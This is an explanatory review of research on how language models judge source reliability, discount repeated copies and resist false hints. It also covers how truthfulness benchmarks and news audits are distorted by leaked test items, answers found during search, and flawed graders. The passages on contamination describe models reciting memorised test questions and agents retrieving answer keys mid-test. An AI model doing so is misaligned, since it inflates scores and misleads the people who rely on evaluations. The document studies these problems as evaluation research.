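Some features of the test push its scores toward zero. The correlations use the raw size of each update, which adds a lot of noise because a question about national income can produce a change millions of times larger than a question about a percentage. The researchers avoided this problem by also comparing pairs of trials that had the same question and multiplier but different sources. Models made the larger update for the more reliable site in 51 or 52 percent of these pairs, counting each tie as half. Many pairs were probably ties, because models left their answers unchanged in about 48 percent of all trials. If half the pairs were ties, 52 percent overall would mean 54 percent among the rest, which is still close to chance.

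Truth discernment has a different bias. A model that always moved halfway toward the claim would move by 5 for the true claim of 60 in the example and by 35 for the false claim of 120. It would therefore score below zero on many questions even though it gave every claim equal weight, so a score near zero may reflect some resistance to false claims.

The test also shows the model only a name and a number, whereas a real page includes a date, an argument and perhaps a link to the data. The wording resembles hearsay, and a model might reasonably discount all hearsay. The researchers checked this with two smaller models by presenting the claim as something the model had found in a web search. Source discernment did not improve, and for GPT-5 Mini it was 0.002. That makes the hearsay explanation less likely, though the models still didn't see full documents.

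All the questions in Learn2Discern have numeric answers, and each site has a single reliability score that covers all subjects. A newspaper with a high score may still be a poor source on teacher numbers in Angola in 1984. No model in the study is newer than GPT-5, and OpenAI has since released several GPT-6 models. The study is therefore good evidence that models up to GPT-5 barely used the names of news sites when revising numeric answers, but it can't show how current models treat complete web pages.

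### When two documents disagree

Models respond more clearly to sources when they have no prior knowledge of the subject. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) invented people, buildings, products and other subjects, and wrote pairs of tables that differed in one fact, such as a person's nationality. They attributed each table to a made-up source and asked 13 open-weight models to choose between the two answers. They measured how much an answer's probability changed when the source labels were added. If a model gives an answer a 50 percent probability without labels and 60 percent when a government agency supports it against a social media user, its preference for the agency is 10 points.

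All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one without. Their combined rankings put government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, which fits the effect of popularity in Learn2Discern. When the researchers asked directly which source was more credible, models usually expressed a stronger preference than their answers had shown.

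*The SMeL Test* uses whole documents that GPT-4o wrote in the style of sources such as Britannica, Reddit and a fan fiction site. The documents describe invented agencies, crimes and disasters, and each comes with a web address. The prompt tells models to ignore sources that are not clearly trustworthy. The table gives models' error rates for fan fiction, alone or alongside a Britannica article.

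| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only fan fiction has the answer | 99.8% | 99.8% | 71.3% |
| Follow Britannica when fan fiction contradicts it | 24.3% | 2.8% | 6.7% |
| Write a summary without using facts from the fan fiction | 29.5% | 48.7% | 6.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always preferred Britannica when it conflicted with the fan fiction, but repeated the fan fiction nearly every time when nothing contradicted it. It seems to have used source quality to choose between conflicting claims, but not to decide whether an uncontradicted claim was reliable enough to repeat. That would leave a model exposed to data voids, such as when only Russian sources had reported the capture of a Ukrainian village, and the report was false.

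The researchers also inserted conflicting details into real news articles, such as a yellow shirt for Colin Powell in one and a pink shirt in another. Gemini sometimes declined to answer because the articles conflicted, even though its response described the Reuters article as more trustworthy. In a summary task, its reasoning included a warning that fan fiction is not a factual source, but its summary included a grant program mentioned only in the fan fiction.

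### When the prompt states how reliable a source is

When a test uses real source names, the model has to recall each source's reputation and then use it. Stating the reliability in the prompt removes the need for recall. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, took this approach with multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They first asked each question without a hint, then added a sentence such as "A source that is correct 90% of the time chose option C", always naming a wrong option. The table shows how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option.

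| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The number moved Gemma strongly and Claude somewhat, but it hardly affected GPT-5.4 or Qwen. A switch counts as a failure in this table, but it can be the right response to the prompt. Suppose a question has ten options, a model gives its own answer a probability of 50 percent and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, and the source's mistakes are also spread evenly. If the source is right 90 percent of the time and names a different option, that option is nine times as likely to be correct as the model's answer. If the source is right 50 percent of the time, the two are equally likely, and at 20 percent the model's answer is four times as likely.

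By that standard, Gemma's pattern comes closest to calibrated trust. GPT-5.4's steadiness protects it from invented claims but would also lead it to ignore a source it should follow. The four models answered 43 to 59 percent of the questions correctly without a hint, so a starting confidence of 50 percent is plausible on average. They were probably more confident on the questions they got right, which would justify fewer switches.

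Very small models did much worse. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave hints on four-option questions to models with roughly 2 to 3 billion weights. Under the weighting formula from truth discovery, a hint from a source that is right with probability *r* should multiply the odds of the option it names by 3*r* / (1 − *r*), where 3 is the number of wrong options. At 25 percent accuracy the source is only guessing, so the factor is 1. At 0 percent the factor is 0, which rules the option out. Yet Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B both moved toward the hinted option even when the prompt described the source as 0 percent accurate. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent should have made the factor 361 times as large, but it grew only about 4.3-fold in Qwen and 1.5-fold in Gemma.

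Hints from "my dog" raised the odds that the models chose the hinted option by a factor of at least 7, and hints from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised them by a factor of about 1.6. The models moved away from an option when a professor told them directly that it was not the answer, but they apparently could not work out from a low accuracy figure that a hint was evidence against the option. Running models this small hundreds of times per question takes little compute, but these results may not apply to much larger ones.

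Showing the track record itself seems to work better. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, gave six models a log of 20 weekly river forecasts from each of two fictional villagers, one right 18 times and the other 10 times. The models then rated how likely a new forecast was to be true, from 0 to 100. They rated the better villager's forecasts 15.5 to 41.1 points higher. Since the forecasts had only two possible outcomes, records of 90 and 50 percent suggest a gap of about 40 points. Qwen3.5 27B came very close to that, while Llama 3.3 70B gave the records less than half the appropriate weight.

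Five of the six models trusted the better forecaster more on natural explanations of village events, such as a fever that spread from goat pens, but hardly more on explanations involving spirits. A model should be careful about applying a source's record on one subject to others, as the news site with accurate football scores showed. The study can't show how much extra trust would have been right, because the stories never reveal the true causes.

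### Why the tests disagree

One reason for the different results is how much each test relies on the model's memory. Learn2Discern uses 132 real sites, many of them obscure, while *Whose Facts Win?* names the type of source and Guan supplies the full record. Models seem to have learned the reputations of famous outlets fairly well. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed image-reading models the same news articles under eight well-known mastheads and asked whether each was a credible news source. One model's responses correlated at 0.88 with professional ratings, compared with 0.41 for the ratings in Learn2Discern. With only eight outlets, the true correlation could be much lower. The researchers also asked the models only to judge the source, not to use that judgment to revise an answer.

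The tests also differ in what a model can use besides the source. In Learn2Discern, it has its own first answer, and a claim three times too large may look wrong regardless of its source. When the people and agencies are invented, the source is almost the only clue. Schuster and colleagues also measured probabilities, so they could detect preferences too weak to change an answer, whereas Learn2Discern records only the answer.

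It also matters whether a model can reason before it answers. The basic Learn2Discern prompt allows only "a numeric answer and nothing else", and Ravikiran and Vohra turned off extended reasoning where they could. Reasoning models made fewer mistakes in *The SMeL Test*, probably because they could state a judgment about each source and then use it. But Guo and colleagues' small models also reasoned before answering, and in some of that reasoning they treated the dog's opinion as evidence.

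### Sources labeled as AI

Few tests examine whether a model trusts information differently simply because it came from a machine. The closest is another part of Ravikiran and Vohra's audit, which presented the same wrong option as a hint from an expert, a majority, a student or "another AI assistant".

| Model | Subject expert | Most people | A student | Another AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
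| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0% | 12.9% | 5.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% | 9.1% | 14.5% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0% | 9.1% | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.0% | 20.4% | 34.7% | 18.1% |

All four models followed the AI much less often than they followed the expert. Claude, Gemma and GPT-5.4 followed it about as often as they followed a source described as right half the time. The models' own accuracy on these questions is also close to half, so discounting the AI this much may be reasonable. However, Ravikiran and Vohra did not measure how often models switch to the same option after an irrelevant sentence, so some of the smallest rates may be noise.

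A model may discount a page labeled as AI-written but favor the same page without the label. In a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, cited by Schuster and colleagues, models resolving a conflict between documents preferred the machine-generated ones. Most machine-written pages have no label, so if that preference still holds, it would probably affect more answers than labels do.

Neither result shows how a model would treat a news article labeled as AI-generated. A direct test would show models the same articles with an AI label, a human byline or no label, and would also vary each article's style without changing its facts. If the publisher and the facts are the same, a model's answers should barely change.

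### Whether repetition counts as support

A second copy of one source's claim adds nothing under the rules for combining reports. Schuster and colleagues tested whether models treat it that way. They set a table from a government agency against a contradictory table from social media and presented the two in three ways.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference |
|---|---|
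| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points |

When the social media version of the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to it from the government's version. It hardly mattered whether the copies came from one account or two. When two accounts shared a single copy, the models still preferred the government's version. They responded mainly to how often the text appeared, and barely to how many sources supported it. A content farm that gets five versions of a page into a prompt would benefit from this, although paraphrases might have less effect than the exact copies in this test.

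Some current models can account for dependence between reports very well when the prompt describes it. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models six reports on a yes-or-no question, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 percent of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly errors within a source were correlated. This table shows how much evidence three matching reports from one source provide, starting from even odds.

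| Correlation within the source | Equivalent independent reports | Probability that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 65% |

The researchers then told the models to count each source only once, which is correct only for perfect copies. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 trials, and their average squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to being wrong by about 21 percentage points. This increase almost exactly equals the error the rule produces, so both models must have been combining the reports nearly perfectly before they were given the instruction.

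The instruction to "count each source once" helped another model, GPT-6 Luna, even though it applied the instruction exactly in only 165 of the 744 trials. The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies. Developers therefore can't assume the instruction is safe, because its value depends on how much copying there is and how well the model already allows for it.

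On the web, nobody tells the model how closely two pages' errors are related. But results from Shao and colleagues suggest that the best models could do the arithmetic if they got this information from a search system that groups pages by origin.

### Remedies at answer time

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to judge the source first. In Learn2Discern, having models rate a site before answering raised source discernment from 0.03 to 0.089, which is still very low. Asking them to reason step by step improved two of the truth-related measures. Asking them to check whether their first answer was correct helped them keep correct answers.

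One prompt described Bayesian updating and told models to treat their first answer as a prior belief and weigh new evidence by the source's reliability. Source discernment improved, but the models changed their answers too much, abandoned more correct ones and had lower truth discernment. The prompt told them to "update significantly" for highly reliable sources, which may have encouraged large changes even when a model had good reason to keep its answer. Bayes' rule would not require this, because a confident model should change its belief only a little after one report.

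Trusting good sources more can also lead a model to scrutinize their articles less. In Liao and Cao's test, the outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as signs that an article was well or badly supported, partly because the test asked whether the source was credible. But a newspaper with a good record can still publish a weak story, so a developer who tries to raise source discernment should check that truth discernment doesn't fall.

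Warnings have a limited effect. Guo and colleagues placed hints inside a mock search result and explicitly warned the models not to trust it. The warning reduced the hint's effect on the odds by a factor of roughly 3 to 7, but the hint still moved both small models toward its answer. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the sources and not to let "simple repetition" influence them, which reduced the effect of repetition but usually not enough to restore the original preferences.

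Training worked better against repetition. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B so that, when a table appeared twice, it gave the answer the original model gave when the table appeared once. With this training and a prompt about credibility, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points in conflicts between a government agency and an unattributed table, and the preference for the government fell from 29.6 to 21.5 points. The result held for types of source that were not in the training data, but it comes from one small model and simple tables. A model trained this way might also give too little weight to independent confirmation, because it has been trained not to change its answer when a second table matches the first.

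*Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) presents a way to train models to use track records when groups of AI agents answer questions together. A model first sees only how its peers performed on earlier questions and summarizes how reliable each one is. It then receives the current question and the peers' answers, and uses the summary to decide how much weight to give each answer. The model learns both steps through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results.

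Hiding the current answers during the first stage prevents a peer's answer from raising the rating the model gives that peer. Learn2Discern's rating prompt lacks this protection because it presents the claim first. A search system could use the same two stages for websites with a record of checked claims on the subject.

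## Testing truthfulness when the web itself has changed

A truthfulness test compares a model's answers with reference answers established in advance. Models learn from the web and search it, and test writers often take these reference answers from it too. As copied and machine-written pages multiply, a model's score can change even if its truthfulness has not.

### What the main tests measure

In the simplest tests, a model answers questions without being able to search. TruthfulQA (2022), the set of questions about popular falsehoods, is now mainly of historical interest because small models that can read search results get 81 to 85 percent on its two-option version. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) consists of harder questions with short factual answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a cleaned set of 1,000 of them, made partly because the original leaned toward certain topics and question formats.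 *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar memory test on subjects that interest many users.

Other tests, such as BrowseComp, let the model search for facts that are hard to find, so their scores combine memory, search skill and judgment of sources. Support checks compare an answer with the documents it was based on but don't assess whether those documents are right. In news audits, people present public chatbots with false claims that are currently circulating and judge the replies.

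### Test questions in the training data

If a test's questions and answers are in the training corpus, a model may recite them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for this in four open base models, which are pretrained models that have not yet been turned into chatbots. The researchers gave each model a few solved questions and a new one, then let it keep writing past its answer. They counted a leak only when the model wrote out another question from the same test word for word, along with its reference answer.

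Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and 80 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But no model reproduced more than 0.3 percent of TriviaQA, the closest of the 20 tests to SimpleQA. The study did not include SimpleQA or TruthfulQA, so there is little direct evidence that such leaks have distorted truthfulness scores.

The researchers also recalculated each model's average with every question detected as leaked marked wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four. This adjustment is harsh, and the resulting score doesn't measure a model's real ability. ERNIE's OpenBookQA score fell from 98.6 to 14.2 percent, but only 14.6 percent of the questions had no detected leak, and it answered about 97 percent of those correctly. It might have done well without the leaks, or it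 might have seen those questions too and not recited them.

Exact matching also misses rewordings. A content farm could plausibly spread a test's answers undetected by having a model paraphrase quiz pages, but nobody seems to have measured this. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) searched the web for 513 questions from the MMLU exam. For 13.8 percent, the top results contained both the correct answer and a good part of the question's wording. The correct answer alone appeared for 25.3 percent, though a short answer can turn up by chance. The figures don't show whether people or machines wrote those pages.

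A leak does less obvious harm to a test of factual memory. A model that learned the date of a treaty from a copied quiz page does know the date. But the score is supposed to represent thousands of facts that are not on the test, and nobody copied those across the web, so the score can overstate how many of them the model knows.

### Answers found during the test

A model that can search the web can find a test's answers online, even if it never saw the test in training. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), from the company Scale AI, named this problem. On three tests, including SimpleQA, search agents found the answers on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, for about 3 percent of questions. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 percent. That lowers the score on a whole test by less than half a percentage point, although the researchers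 suspect that other sites leak answers too. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that a model can find answers this way even when the test was published after the model's release.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six sets of medical questions, many of which circulate on exam-preparation sites. They distinguished three events: a search result that points to test material, a page that contains the question, and a page that contains both the question and its answer. Only the last consistently helped the agent.

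The worst affected set was MedMCQA, where the main agent found a page with the answer for 24 percent of the questions. Counting no answer as wrong, the agent's current answer was right 19 percent of the time just before it found the page and 79 percent of the time just after. Its final answer was right for about 95 percent of these questions and about 85 percent of the others. If the two groups were equally hard, finding these pages raised its overall score by 2 or 3 percentage points.

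Wang and colleagues report that finding test material online inflated an agent's score by up to 4 percent on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8 percent and its score of 20.8 percent on questions where no search result pointed to test material. But the agent found an actual answer for only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers can have added at most 2 points. The rest of the difference may be because the questions whose search results did point to test material were easier.

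A high leak rate can also have little effect on the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another of the six sets. It scored 97 percent without search, which left little room for improvement, and 99 percent with it.

Models can also distort a search test by answering from memory. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, models with search turned off answered up to 44.5 percent of BrowseComp's questions but fewer than 2 percent of those in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which uses recent facts. With search turned on, they scored about 25 to 40 points lower on LiveBrowseComp than on BrowseComp, and their ranking changed. This distortion is much larger than any researchers have measured from models finding answers during a test.

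New questions deal with both problems until someone copies them onto the web. Wang and colleagues recommend having every agent search the same fixed collection of pages. This makes comparisons fairer, but it can't test how a system handles junk published after the collection was made.

### Reference answers and graders

Machine text could also corrupt a test's answer key. Every answer in the memory test of *The FACTS Leaderboard* must have support in Wikipedia, and detectors have flagged more than 5 percent of new English Wikipedia articles as machine-written. Suppose 30 of a test's 1,000 reference answers repeat a mistake that models commonly make, and two models each answer 90 percent of the other 970 questions correctly. On the 30 flawed questions, the first model gives the true answers, which are marked wrong, and the second repeats the mistake. The first scores 87.3 percent and the second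 90.3 percent, although the first is more truthful.

No one seems to have measured how often this happens. The risk should be greater for obscure or recent subjects, because popular questions probably draw on older articles with many editors. Ordinary mistakes in answer keys are easier to find. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) examined 50 cases in which its program disagreed with human labels about whether a document supported a claim. In 28 of them the label was wrong, either because it was out of date or because the annotator had made a mistake.

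Language models often grade these tests, and a grader may make the same factual errors as the model being tested. This matters little when the grader only compares a short answer with a key, but more when it has to judge without a key whether a statement is true.

Suppose a model and its grader are each wrong about 20 percent of yes-or-no claims. If their errors were independent, the grader would agree with the model 68 percent of the time, and the model's measured accuracy would be 12 points too low. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, the figure found earlier for judges from different companies, they would agree 86 percent of the time. Measured accuracy would then be 6 points too high, and the grader would pass about two-thirds of the model's false claims. The size of this effect in real truthfulness tests is unknown.

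### Supported by its citations and still false

A false answer can pass a perfect support check. Liu and colleagues gave a model ten search results for a TruthfulQA question about whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. When the researchers pointed out that the documents disagreed and let it answer again, it switched to the false answer that chewing gum is illegal, because four authoritative-looking documents supported that answer.

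Many support checks count a claim as supported if any document backs it. Liu and colleagues designed ConflictScore to keep the disagreement visible. A program splits an answer into single claims and labels each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. One score is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. The other takes, for each claim,

contradicting documents / (supporting + contradicting documents),

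and averages this over all claims. Lower scores are better.

Suppose a chatbot says that a village bridge is made of stone and opened in 1887. It has retrieved four pages, all of which say the bridge is stone. The county archive's page gives the correct year, 1878, while three content-farm pages have copied the wrong one. A simple check gives the answer full marks because each claim has some support. ConflictScore detects the dispute over the year. No page contradicts the stone claim and one of the four contradicts the date, so the second score is (0 + 1/4) / 2 = 0.125, where lower is better. If the chatbot had given the correct year, the score would have been worse, at (0 + 3/4) / 2 = 0.375, because the measure gives all four pages equal weight even though three are copies.

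An answer that gives both years could get a perfect score of 0 if the program reads it as one claim. Giving both years here would put a copied typing error on a par with the archive, though it is often the right way to report a real dispute.

ConflictScore is still useful for finding disagreements. It correctly identified whether documents conflicted in 93 percent of 2,293 test items. By its measure, 51 percent of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports on contested subjects were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Telling the model to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this only to 50 percent.

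Liu and colleagues then used the detected conflicts as feedback on TruthfulQA. Four models scored 80.87 to 84.85 percent with search results alone, and 83.16 to 88.96 percent after seeing the conflicts and answering again. Telling the models to consider the evidence carefully produced part of this gain even without ConflictScore.

The researchers acknowledge that the method ignores source reliability, and they ran a small trial to address this. One model, gpt-oss-20b, first rated how trustworthy the retrieved documents were and then answered again. Its score rose from 85.03 to 85.19 percent. On a test of about 800 questions, that is roughly one more correct answer, which could easily be chance. The trial also relied on the model's own ratings of the documents instead of a checked record.

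### Audits of answers about the news

News audits avoid some of these problems because people judge the answers and the questions are new. The best known come from NewsGuard, the company behind the disputed Pravda figure. Its regular audit tests chatbots on ten false claims. According to Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025), NewsGuard presents each claim as a neutral question, a leading question and a request from someone with malicious aims.

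NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18 percent in August 2024 to 35 percent in August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a share of just over 28 percent for January 2026.

These numbers rest on few claims. Each chatbot answers three prompts for each of ten claims, so the 10 percent that The Decoder reports for Claude in August 2025 was three answers out of 30. The failure rate in NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), which counts refusals as failures, also fell from 40 percent in June 2025 to 25 percent in July, and chatbots probably did not improve that much in a month.

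Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that between the two August audits, companies gave chatbots web access and made them decline fewer questions. Suppose a chatbot declines 30 of 100 questions and repeats a falsehood in 18 of its 70 answers. If it starts answering every question and errs at the same rate, it will repeat about 26 falsehoods, although its judgment hasn't changed. Some of the rise in repeated falsehoods may therefore come from fewer refusals, and some from poor pages found by search.

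NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR ran a test in July 2026, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They asked six chatbots one neutral and one leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, or by groups aligned with them. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it challenged the claim at the start, analyzed the premise or sources accurately and reached the correct conclusion.

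NPR also found that chatbots left a false story unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did, while the AI summaries above those results did so more often than the results themselves. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links. One such answer, from Meta AI, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its warning that official confirmation was missing came six paragraphs in.

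The NPR result doesn't prove that chatbots have improved since January, because the test left out malicious requests and used different chatbots and claims. A more basic weakness of both audits is that they test only false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. An audit should also include true stories that look equally doubtful.

Publishing an audit can also make it less useful for later tests, because chatbots can find the fact-checks online. Repeating a test then partly measures whether the chatbot found the fact-check. Google told NPR that some of its answers had already changed. However, chatbots may repeat a false claim even after a fact-check is published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, got misinformation from several chatbots both before and after it wrote about the claims. Keeping the questions secret prevents contamination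 but stops others from checking the work, which was one objection to NewsGuard's Pravda audit.

The largest audit used ordinary questions about the news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists judged 2,709 answers that four assistants had given in May and June 2025 and found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of them. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted that figure in July 2026.

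The 45 percent includes missing sources, poor context and opinions presented as fact, so it is not an error rate. About 20 percent of the answers had significant problems with accuracy, including misquotations. The results for each assistant show how much sourcing and accuracy can differ. The last column of this table covers general factual accuracy and excludes the separate question about quotations.

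| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |

Gemini had by far the worst sourcing of the assistants but the fewest answers with serious factual errors. It did have the most trouble with direct quotes.

The design has several limits. Journalists judged how the assistants treated work from the journalists' own employers, though they did not know which assistant had written each answer. Each prompt asked the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible, which most users would not do. Broadcasters that normally block AI crawlers let them in for the test. The assistants were free versions, and ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old.

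In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier round to 37 percent. Some of this drop may be due to easier questions, because the organizers had to choose them further in advance and so included fewer fast-moving stories.

### A test that separates the causes

None of these tests can show whether a model trusts a page because of its style, its publisher or the number of pages that agree. Learn2Discern and the experiments with invented sources come closer, but no published test seems to vary claim accuracy, authorship, publisher and independence separately. One could work like this:

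1. Researchers write yes-or-no questions about invented places and settle each true answer with a coin toss, so that neither memory nor the live web can help.
2. They invent publishers and give the model a log of each one's earlier claims. Some publishers are right 95 percent of the time and others 60 percent.
3. They create reports that are true at the publisher's usual rate, and build sets of five pages. In some sets all five pages restate one report, and in others each page has its own.
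4. People and language models each write a version of every page, with exactly the same facts. A random draw decides which version the model sees.
5. The model searches a sealed collection of these pages. It gives an answer and a probability, or declines to answer.

Accuracy can't be fully independent of the publisher, because each publisher has a set reliability. The researchers can match each publisher's mix of true and false claims to that reliability and report results separately for each publisher. The pages also need clues to their origin, such as a credit line, or no system could tell copies from independent reports.

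For accuracy, the researchers would count correct answers. For calibration, they could use the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. To score abstention, they could give 1 point for a right answer, take away 9 for a wrong one and give 0 for declining. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

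*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9

points from answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above 90 percent. The table applies this rule to one question, whether a museum opens on Mondays, starting from even odds.

| Pages found | Probability of "yes" | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| One page by a person says yes, from a 95% publisher | 95% | Answer yes |
| The same page rewritten by a model, with the same publisher and facts | 95% | Answer yes |
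| Five pages say yes, all restating one report from a 60% publisher | 60% | Decline, and explain that there is only one weak source |
| Five independent reports say yes, each from a 60% publisher | 88% | Decline to commit, but call yes likely |
| A 95% publisher says yes, and five rewrites of one report from a 60% publisher say no | 93% | Answer yes and mention the dispute |
| Two independent 95% publishers disagree | 50% | Decline and describe the disagreement |

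The third row shows why calibration needs its own score. The weak report is right 60 percent of the time, so a model that treats its five copies as independent will often still give the correct answer. But it will assign that answer a probability of 88 percent, and its average squared error will be 0.32. A model that correctly assigns 60 percent will have an error of 0.24. A model that ignores the pages and always assigns 50 percent will have an error of 0.25, which is still better than counting the copies as confirmation.

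With 1,000 questions in each of two conditions and accuracy near 80 percent, chance would typically shift the difference in accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Showing the same model both versions of each page, in separate conversations, would measure the effect of authorship more precisely.

In the basic version, authorship is unrelated to accuracy, so any consistent difference in how much the model trusts human-written and machine-written pages would be a bias. A second version could make one publisher's machine-written pages less accurate and show this in the publisher's log. A well-calibrated model should then trust that publisher's machine-written pages less, but trust other publishers' pages as much as before.
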